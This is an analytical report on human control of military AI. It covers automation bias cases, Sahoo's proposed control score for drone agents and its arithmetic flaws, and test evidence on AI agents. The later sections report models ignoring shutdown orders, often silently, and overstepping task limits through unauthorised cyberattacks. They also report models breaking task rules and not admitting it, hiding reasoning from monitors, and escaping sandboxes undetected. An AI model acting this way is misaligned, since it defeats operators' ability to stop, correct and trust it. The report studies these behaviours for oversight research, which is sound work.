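An operator with the time and the power to abort an attack still has to notice that something is wrong with it. People who work with automated advice can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It causes errors of commission (acting on bad advice) and errors of omission (doing nothing because the machine raised no alarm). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is sound.

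Distrusting a machine can be as deadly as automation bias, the subject of most warnings about military AI. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, acted on their own wrong judgement.

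A supervisor can also have the authority to overrule a machine and still make no difference. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish discuss "nominal" human control, in which a person has too little time, understanding or power to affect what the system does. They draw on NATO research that identifies six dimensions of control: a free choice of actions, a means of changing the system's behaviour, time to decide, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. An officer with a "reject" button has a means of changing the system's behaviour and perhaps a free choice of actions. Without the other four, the officer has no particular reason to reject one target rather than another.

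Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that the human supervisor may have only a nominal role, and notes that people defer to machines more under the kind of stress common in war. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that AI output looks authoritative, and that the legal and professional risks of a wrong choice make commanders even more likely to defer. An officer who rejects a recommended target that later fires on friendly troops will have to explain the decision, while one who approves a bad target can at least cite the system's recommendation.

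### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The screen of an American Patriot battery showed the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the crew. The Patriot sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

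Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. According to the summary, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, while the account by Americans for Responsible Innovation puts it at ten seconds or less. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent fit them. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace.

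If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The minute they had was therefore long enough to prevent the shooting, but they had little to check the warning against. The inquiry also found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

On 2 April a Patriot battery killed an American Navy pilot in an F/A-18. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist and fired automatically after the order to make the launchers ready. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but not a war in which nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The board wanted operators to have more involvement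 and control.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to automatic settings. The Army had taught its crews to behave this way, although automation bias usually refers to a weakness in the individual. A better-designed warning might not have helped a crew trained to believe it.

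### What the experiments found

Horowitz (the former Pentagon official) and Kahn ran the largest experiment on the subject and published the final version of their paper in 2024. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Each participant had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants did five practice rounds, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

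Participants gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received advice. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or switch.

After AI advice, people with the least AI background switched their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But the differences are modest, and switching is not itself a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five on the practice questions, barely better than guessing, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice.

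In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have made this mistake. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

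Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that distrust was far more common than automation bias. These figures probably overstate distrust. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). They therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and so had no reason to change their answer.

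The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was supposedly well tested and 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. An army that exaggerated how well it had tested a system could mislead careful officers the most, because they would take the testing into account.

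The closest simulation of real targeting is in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the gap. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias, but urges caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

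This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a colleague's. It is weaker evidence on whether they catch errors, because an officer could be warier of software than of people and still approve nine bad targets out of ten from either. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) also wondered whether participants behaved differently because they were being observed.

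*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes an experiment in Australia in which 81 officer cadets played a gunner protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips in which a person appeared holding a weapon, a camera or a phone, and decided whether to shoot. AI labels on the screen were correct, incorrect or absent. The labels had no significant effect on whether the cadets decided correctly, even after the researchers blurred the video to make the AI more useful. In an article on the project, the Australian Army Research Centre questions the common assumption that people always give a machine's output at least some weight. But with only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

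None of these experiments is very close to a command post, though each comes closer in some respects than in others.

| Experiment | What resembles a command post | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Time pressure and incomplete information | Untrained civilians, most of whom were bad at the task |
| Kahn and colleagues | Future Army officers | Students doing a 12-minute survey for a little course credit |
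| *Black Box Warfare* | Military personnel and a copy of a real interface | Imaginary strikes; the main result concerns approval, not accuracy |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Officer cadets making decisions to fire | A gunner's view of one person, not a staff's list of targets |

Experiments on senior officers are rarer. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, but it measured what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions, not whether they notice its mistakes.

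Automation bias may be worse in practice than in the aircraft test, for two reasons. First, participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer with a target list sees the machine's answer first. Second, the advice in the test was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. An officer who has seen a program get 500 targets right may barely check the next one.

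### Lavender and the twenty-second review

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a program called Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The report cited six unnamed intelligence officers. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

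The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, states the military's principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force, but also lists automation bias as a challenge.

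Later accounts support parts of each version. The NZ Herald reports that Lavender gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. This is hard to reconcile with the military's denial. But Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

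Nobody outside the Israeli military can settle whether officers caught the program's mistakes without records of how long each approval took and what the officer looked at. What officers looked at matters at least as much as how long they took, because if they checked only whether the target was a man, even a long check could not have shown whether he was a militant. The error rate would then have depended almost entirely on the program and on the score that commanders accepted.

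The NZ Herald also reports that several officers worried that intelligence reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether the information came from human analysts or software. A general who doesn't know that a claim came from software cannot decide to examine it more closely for that reason.

### Minab: what is known about AI's role

Much of the public information about the Minab school strike comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, but the physical facts are the best established. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* concludes from video, satellite imagery and interviews that guided weapons directly hit the school, along with 12 structures in the military compound next door. This makes a stray missile unlikely and suggests that someone had chosen the school as a target. The outdated entry in the American targeting database would explain that choice.

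American forces used AI in the campaign. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who said AI helped staff process large amounts of information quickly while humans still made the final decision on what to attack. It also cites a Washington Post report that the Maven Smart System generated and ranked targets.

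The claim that AI contributed to this strike is less certain. It comes from those officials, who said some staff relied too heavily on Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to the Hindustan Times, the officials also blamed the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. The New Indian Express points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. These accounts also do not establish that Maven proposed the school as a target or moved it up the list.

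If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission: they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. The aircraft experiments could not detect this kind of error, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice. The low rates of automation bias among West Point cadets are therefore little evidence that people avoid it.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a finding that does not depend on what the software did. At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control as AI does more of the work of identifying and recommending targets and leaves less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that their concern extended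 beyond weapons that select and engage targets themselves. The warning is consistent with the officials' account of Minab, but it concerns AI targeting in general and does not show what caused this strike.

### Which remedies work?

Training is the most common proposal. The West Point results are encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused them. The cadets had volunteered for a military career, knew more about AI and were better at the task to begin with. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a trial in which 32 working intelligence analysts made 2,544 judgements about whether images were real or AI-generated. Training made them better at telling the two apart. That would help an analyst reject a fake photograph, but doubting a target recommendation is a different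 skill.

The Patriot crew was fully trained too, so the content of the training matters more than the amount. Operators need to practice on cases where the machine is wrong and find out afterwards what they missed. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends that units appoint a responsible AI officer to record system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already record other mishaps. Those records would be a good source of training cases.

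Explanations have a weaker record. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested whether AI-written analysis helped people predict others' incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. The analysis made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how often they followed wrong advice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when the AI was wrong, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgement had less than half the odds of answering correctly that unassisted people had. People who saw only its judgement did not do significantly worse than unassisted people, which suggests that the supporting evidence and reasoning made wrong answers harder to reject.

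This is also relevant to the Israeli result, in which more detail made officers as willing to approve targets from the software as targets from human colleagues. That is an improvement if the targets are sound, but the detail could also lead officers to approve bad ones.

Showing people the AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people who saw a confidence score alongside the evidence and reasoning still did much worse than unassisted people when the AI was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people the AI's two most likely answers when its confidence was low. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the AI had got right and did not change significantly on those it had got wrong. The paper interprets this as a sign of overreliance, but showing two answers at least did not significantly lower accuracy when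 the AI was wrong, as showing explanations did. A targeting program could show "barracks" and "school" side by side, but only if "school" was among its likely answers, which it might not have been for a program working from the Minab database entry.

A forced delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because new radar data was arriving every moment. It would do less for an officer looking at an old database entry, because waiting doesn't correct the entry. What people do during the delay also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) made people stop and think about AI-generated plans for writing tasks. Those who had to consider the plan's assumptions missed errors least often, and those who had to consider "what if" questions missed them most often. Only the difference between those two groups was significant. Writing tasks are very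 different from targeting, but the right question at Minab was also about assumptions: what is this target's classification based on, and how old is it?

Independent second review is the safeguard with the strongest reasoning behind it, but there is little direct evidence that it works. If two reviewers each catch half of all errors, together they catch three-quarters, provided the errors the first misses are no harder than others for the second to spot. Two officers who consult the same database may catch no more than one would. The second reviewer should therefore use a different source and reach a judgement before seeing the machine's answer or the first reviewer's.

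Reviewers who don't see the AI's answer can get questions wrong that the AI got right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports an experiment in which people answered parts of a question without seeing the AI's overall answer. They showed no sign of overreliance, but on the questions the AI had got right they scored only 35.8%, against 43.5% for people working without help. Commanders may want to reserve blind review for targets where a mistake could kill many civilians.

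Lower caseloads would make all of this easier. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, so twenty officers working eight-hour days could finish early on the second day. At ten minutes each, the same officers would need 39 days. None of these experiments varied the caseload, so there is no good estimate of how many more errors the longer review would catch. But an officer probably could not check a second source in 20 seconds.

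An army can reduce each reviewer's workload by adding reviewers or considering fewer targets. Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany suggest a stricter legal test for AI-assisted strikes, such as requiring a high-value target for any strike that would harm civilians. They want to preserve restraint, since the law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. A shorter target list would also give reviewers more time for each name. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value target" would be difficult to define, and a commander under pressure might define the term broadly.

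### People make these errors without AI too

Defenders of military AI can fairly object that all of this holds machines to a standard people have never met. The Vincennes crew overruled a correct system, and at Minab people had failed to keep the targeting database up to date.

The Australian experiment gives some idea of how bad unaided judgement can be. In the clearer videos, the cadets had an estimated 94% chance of deciding correctly when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only a 32% chance when the same person held an unusually shaped camera. They would have shot the person with the camera about two times in three. They were usually confident in their decisions, even when they were wrong. Correct AI labels could have prevented many of these mistakes if the cadets had paid attention to them.

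The right test compares how staff alone, the software alone, and the two together judge the same past cases. The two together will not always do best, because a reviewer who rejects more good recommendations than bad ones makes an accurate program's results worse. An army that tests only the software would miss this.

The comparison has to count errors as well as error rates, because AI changes the number of targets. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with a program that could produce 50 in a day. Suppose a staff working without AI approves 100 targets a month and 10% are wrong. With AI and careful review, it approves 1,000 and 3% are wrong. Its judgement is much better, but it now makes 30 wrongful strikes a month instead of 10.

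## Can control over AI agents be measured during a mission?

Unlike a program that recommends targets, an AI agent keeps working without waiting for an officer's answer. This makes a rule built around giving orders harder to apply. Commanders normally assume that an order has a fairly settled meaning and that a subordinate who gets a new one will change course, but these assumptions may not hold for an agent. If an officer tells it to watch a river crossing, it has to work out which roads belong to the crossing and what is worth watching, and a new sensor report may change its answer. If the officer then tells it to ignore one of those roads, it revises its plan to include the correction, but the result may be much like the old plan.

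Agents can also work for many hours between orders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave two OpenAI models a single objective in a simulated company network and left them to work on their own. The median run took 15.4 hours with the newer model and 42.6 hours with the older one, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An officer who gave such an agent an order in the morning might not think about it again until the evening.

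Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, argue that AI cannot yet interpret intent accurately. They want commanders to keep the ability to "initiate, monitor, intervene, redirect or terminate" action at every level, and to have real-time metrics and warnings early enough to prevent harm. They list qualities that the metrics should assess, such as precision and speed of response, but give no formulas. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, March 2026) gives formulas. It describes six ways to lose control of a military agent, proposes a measure for each and combines the measures into one score that a commander could watch during a mission.

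### Six failures and six measures

An agent may misread an order, for instance because false reports planted by an enemy have changed how it understands the situation. It may "absorb" a correction, formally accepting the new order but replanning in a way that leaves its behaviour mostly unchanged. It may also give more weight to its own evidence that a truck is carrying rockets than to the operator's statement that it isn't.

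The other three failures build up over time or across a group. Small, individually authorised steps can add up to something nobody can undo. On a long mission, the operator's understanding of the agent goes out of date, and corrections based on it stop making sense. In a group, one agent's odd behaviour can trigger defensive reactions in the others, and those reactions then look odd too, until the operator has lost control of all the agents.

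Sahoo considers four of these failures to have no counterpart in older automation. A drone that flies between fixed points, for example, cannot misinterpret an instruction. Because human subordinates can misinterpret orders, armies have long made them repeat orders back and report regularly. Several of Sahoo's measures apply similar checks to software.

| Failure | What to measure | Score from 0 to 1 | Alert below |
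|---|---|---|---|
| Misread orders | *d* = average distance between intended and actual meaning, from 0 to 1 | n₁ = 1 − *d* | 0.7 |
| Absorbed corrections | *R* = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change | n₂ = *R* ÷ target, at most 1 | 0.6 |
| Resisted beliefs | *G* = largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's | n₃ = 1 − *G* ÷ largest tolerable gap, at least 0 | 0.6 |
| Irreversible steps | *U* = sum of the irreversibility scores of all actions so far | n₄ = 1 − *U* ÷ budget, at least 0 | 0.3 |
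| Outdated picture | *T* = time since the last confirmed update | n₅ = 1 − *T* ÷ longest tolerable time, at least 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss of the group | Number of agents that respond correctly and follow their last orders | n₆ = that number ÷ all agents | 0.7 |

The third measure compares how confident the agent and the operator are. If a drone is 90% confident that a building is a command post and the operator is 30% confident, the gap is 0.6. The fourth measure scores every action from 0 (such as reading a database) to 1 (such as transmitting permission to release a weapon). The commander sets a budget for the mission, and an agent that uses it up has to pause and ask for new authority. The sixth measure tests whether each agent carries out small, harmless orders sent by the system.

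The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

Control Quality Score = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Taking the minimum is cautious and sensible. An agent that scored 1 on five measures and 0 on corrections would average 0.83 despite ignoring every correction, while its minimum would be 0. The score then determines how much the agents are allowed to do.

| Score | Level | What the agents may do |
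|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | Continue, with more frequent updates and test orders |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Take reversible actions only; the irreversibility budget is frozen |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Protect themselves and hold position; anything else needs explicit approval |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return to base, hold position or power down |

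Software outside the agent would enforce these limits, much as in Oktenli's proposal for checking permissions. Any score below 0.6 also requires a review after the mission.

### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo works through a hypothetical mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. Sahoo invented every number to show how the parts would fit together, so the example is not evidence that the score works.

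| Minute | n₁ orders | n₂ corrections | n₃ beliefs | n₄ budget left | n₅ updates | n₆ group | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 | Normal |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 | Elevated |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 | Restricted |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 | Elevated |
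| 45 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 | Normal |

At minute 23 an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones treat the data as real with high confidence, but the operator has not accepted it, so the belief measure falls to 0.64. The commander asks for more frequent updates and sends the three drones a test order.

At minute 28 the commander tells all the drones to disregard the supposed target. Two of the three comply fully. The third, which has gathered more of the false evidence, acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the area. The score drops to 0.58, and all eight drones are now limited to reversible actions.

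Five minutes later the commander resets the third drone's beliefs, returning its confidence in the disputed assessments to neutral. The drone then rebuilds those assessments from sources the operator has verified. The system also flags the false data feed for the other drones. The score rises to 0.71 and then, after a scheduled update at minute 45, to 0.86. Sahoo gives only the overall score for that update.

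### Problems in the arithmetic

The recovery at the end cannot happen as described, because each action adds to the irreversibility total and nothing subtracts from it. Each drone has a budget of 5.0, so a remaining share of 0.71 means it has used 1.45. A final score of 0.86 requires every measure to be at least 0.86, so the drone could have used no more than 0.70. Unless somebody reset the total or raised the budget to about 10.4, the score could not rise above 0.71, and the mission would stay at the Elevated level until the drones landed.

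Sahoo's appendix allows commanders to "authorize budget replenishment", but no one does so in the example. If the commander did, the control score would jump even though the drones' earlier actions would be no easier to undo. This is defensible if the commander has reviewed and accepted those actions, but the display should then make clear that the score rose because of the commander's authorization, not because the drones became easier to control.

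Because the overall score is a minimum, it can never be higher than the share of the budget that remains. A drone that has used 40% of its budget is therefore on the edge of the Restricted level, where the budget freezes. If a commander grants a drone a budget of 5.0, it can in practice use only about 2.0. The separate low-budget alert, at 0.3, would come only after the drone had dropped to the Minimal level.

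The measure for corrections has a different problem, because its target seems to change partway through. At the start, the drones carry out 92% of the intended change and score 0.92, which implies a target of 1.0. At minute 33, they carry out 88% and score 0.88, which implies the same target. But at minute 28, they carry out 40% and score 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. If the target were 1.0 throughout, both this measure and the overall score would be 0.40 at minute 28. Below that overall score, the drones must hold position and ask permission for almost everything.

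Sahoo may have meant the target to depend on the size of the correction, since 0.6 is also the paper's minimum for certifying that a system handles moderate corrections. But with that target, a drone that carries out 60% of an order gets the full score, and the alert sounds only if it carries out less than 36%. In the example, the alert for corrections never sounds because 0.67 is above 0.6, although Sahoo describes the measure as below its threshold in a figure caption.

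The drone's partial disobedience does not affect the overall score either. The 0.58 at minute 28 comes from the belief measure, and it would have been the same if the third drone had obeyed completely and the other figures had not changed. Sahoo writes that the minimum reflected the compound effect of the two failures, but a minimum reflects only the worse one. A commander watching only the overall score could not have known that a drone was carrying out less than half of a direct order.

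The group measure also stays at 1.0 at minute 28. By Sahoo's formula it should fall to 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875, because one of the eight drones was not following its orders. The correction would not have changed the overall score, and most of these errors would be easy to fix. But they are in a short example that Sahoo designed to show the system working. An army would need to test the formulas on far messier data before using them to decide what a drone may do.

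### Who decides what the agent should have done?

Two of the measures require someone to state what the agent should have understood or done. This is feasible before deployment, when a panel of operators writes down what each test instruction means and evaluators compare that with what the agent does. There is no panel during a mission, yet in the example the figure drifts from 0.95 to 0.91 within half an hour. Sahoo does not explain who would supply the intended meanings during the mission, or how software would calculate the distance between two meanings. The paper lists the problem of calculating this distance among its limitations.

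Intended behaviour is easier to specify when an order has a clear numerical target, such as moving all sensor time away from one area, than when it has none, such as "be more careful near the village". The formula also measures the size of a change but not its direction. Read literally, it would give a score of 1.0 to a drone that flew one kilometre south when it should have flown one kilometre north.

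The belief measure treats any disagreement between agent and operator as a loss of control, whoever is right. Aboard the Vincennes, the combat system was right and the crew was wrong, but under Sahoo's rules their disagreement would still have lowered the score. An agent would also have had to defer to the crew's explicit override unless doing so broke a built-in safety rule. Deference may still be the right rule for a chain of command, but a commander could not tell from a low score which side had made the mistake.

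Automation bias would improve the score, because an operator who adopts the agent's confidence as their own reduces the gap to zero. A targeting agent and an officer who both relied on the outdated database entry for the school at Minab would have agreed perfectly. The measure therefore works only if the operator judges independently.

The thresholds have no empirical basis. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibrating, and the paper doesn't show that a score of 0.58 is more dangerous than one of 0.62, although the two lead to different restrictions. To find out, researchers would have to run many exercises, record the scores and check whether low scores predicted that agents would disobey or cause harm. They could then set the thresholds where the risk rises.

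Workload could be a problem too. If eight drones each send an update every 15 minutes and one officer has to confirm them all, that officer has to read 32 an hour, or about one every two minutes. Enemies could also feed in false data to lower the score, which would restrict the drones without shooting at them. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests testing for it before deployment. Drones that stop whenever someone jams their radio link have a similar weakness.

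Despite these criticisms, the main idea still holds that control over an agent comes in degrees and can decline without anyone noticing. In Sahoo's illustration, an agent carries out 95% of a correction in a test before deployment, but only 40% after hours of working with bad data. The operator would have no obvious reason to worry, because the log would show that the agent had acknowledged the order. Directive 3000.09 requires approval before fielding, which is too early to detect this kind of decline.

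Some of the measures could be useful without the combined score. An officer can already count the minutes since the last confirmed update and the number of drones that have answered the latest order. If an order has a measurable target, the officer can also check how much of the order each drone has carried out. Showing these figures separately for each drone would be better than merging them into one number whose meaning depends on untested thresholds.

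### Do current models accept correction?

Sahoo's figures are invented, so they are not evidence of how agents respond to correction. Most of the evidence comes from tests on civilian computer tasks.

The simplest correction is an order to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests in which one of seven models received this order partway through a task. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on a set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions of real developers' work. Four models failed to comply in at most 1.1% of tests on both the programming and the command-line tasks, but Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, did so in 11.7% of the command-line tests.

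These rates are low for a single agent but less reassuring for a group. If eight agents each independently ignored a stop order 3.6% of the time, at least one would ignore it in about a quarter of cases. The rates also varied between tasks, so a unit that tested its agents only on the first set would have underestimated the problem.

The signature check made a large difference. Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, always complied on the command-line tasks when the check was in place, but failed to comply 23% of the time in a smaller set of tests without it. Across all seven models, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning that the agent continued without refusing, so a supervisor who watched only for refusals would have missed most of them.

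An agent that ignores an unverified order may be working correctly, because an enemy could have sent it. Biyani and colleagues also tested fake stop orders without a signature check, and found that the models most obedient to real orders tended to be the easiest to stop with fake ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake orders. A military agent therefore needs a reliable way to tell whether an order comes from its chain of command. Verification alone is not enough, since some agents confirmed that the order was genuine and carried on anyway, often giving unfinished work as the reason.

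Changing an agent's task partway through is harder than stopping it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on website tasks while users added to, revised or withdrew parts of their requests. When users added a requirement, the best of six models completed about 55% of the tasks and the weakest about 23%. Many of those failures may be due to the difficulty of the tasks, because agents also fail at web tasks when nobody interrupts them. The models are about a year old, and newer ones are much more capable.

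Zou and colleagues describe a failure that closely resembles an absorbed correction. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the route planner, so the final comparison was for the wrong journey. This looks more like poor record-keeping than resistance, but the result for the user was the same as if the agent had resisted. An officer who moved a convoy's starting point would have the same problem if the agent accepted the change and then booked fuel along the old road.

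Agents also go beyond their orders. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone outside the limits of their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the industry. The institute paused its riskiest tests and introduced real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls before resuming most of its work.

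AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, it completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for its predecessor, and it often recognised the task's limits in its written reasoning before crossing them. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the figures measure what the model attempts, not what the public version would manage to do. Unauthorised attacks became much less common when the instructions stated that anything not listed was off limits, so commanders should write out an agent's limits in full, including those that a human subordinate would take for granted.

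### Are agents becoming harder to monitor?

Much of Sahoo's system depends on what the agent reports about itself, including its confidence, its plans and its summaries of what it has done. Tests give little reason to rely on those reports alone. In July 2026 AISI published results from 475 test runs on each of five leading models, all of which broke the rules of their tasks in some runs. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that, when asked, the models both acknowledged what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive, but it named military decision-making as a field where such behaviour could be especially dangerous.

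The main alternative to asking an agent is to watch it. Developers commonly use a second AI model to read an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI report published on 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call an agent monitorable to the extent that it "can be caught when it does something undesirable". They found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

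One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested had solved only problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning would miss any planning the agent did not write down.

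Models have also become better at controlling their written reasoning. An OpenAI study of 13 models, covered in Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* in March 2026, found that they could alter this reasoning on request in at most about 15% of cases. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra could do so in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was moderately long, Financial Express reports. These tests don't show how often a model hides anything unprompted. A model can also become harder to check even as its overall behavior improves. OpenAI found that Astra produced about half as many serious warning signs as its predecessor in a simulation of the company's internal coding work.

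AISI also tested whether models could escape restricted computing environments without triggering a monitor with access only to their actions. In the weakest of these simulated environments, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

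AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself. For a military agent, the safest measurements are those that don't pass through the agent. In Sahoo's example, the third drone acknowledged the order to look elsewhere. The operator could have checked whether it had complied by using data from the camera mount, which records where the camera is pointing regardless of what the drone reports.

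## How does control work in an intelligence agency?

An intelligence agency that uses AI to work out what a foreign general is planning cannot check the answer as easily as an operator can check a drone's camera. This is because the answer is a judgement, and the truth may emerge years later or never. NSPM-11 still holds intelligence agencies to the same definition of controllability as the armed forces, but the agencies have a different chain of command and different ways of correcting mistakes.

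### Who is in charge

The President is at the top of the intelligence chain too. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) is next. Congress created the post in 2004, after the September 11 attacks, to make the intelligence agencies work together. The DNI heads a group of 18 agencies and offices called the intelligence community, sets their priorities and prepares most of their budget. But the DNI doesn't command them as a general commands a division. The CIA's director reports to the DNI but runs the agency's operations, and most of the other agencies belong to departments with their own secretaries.

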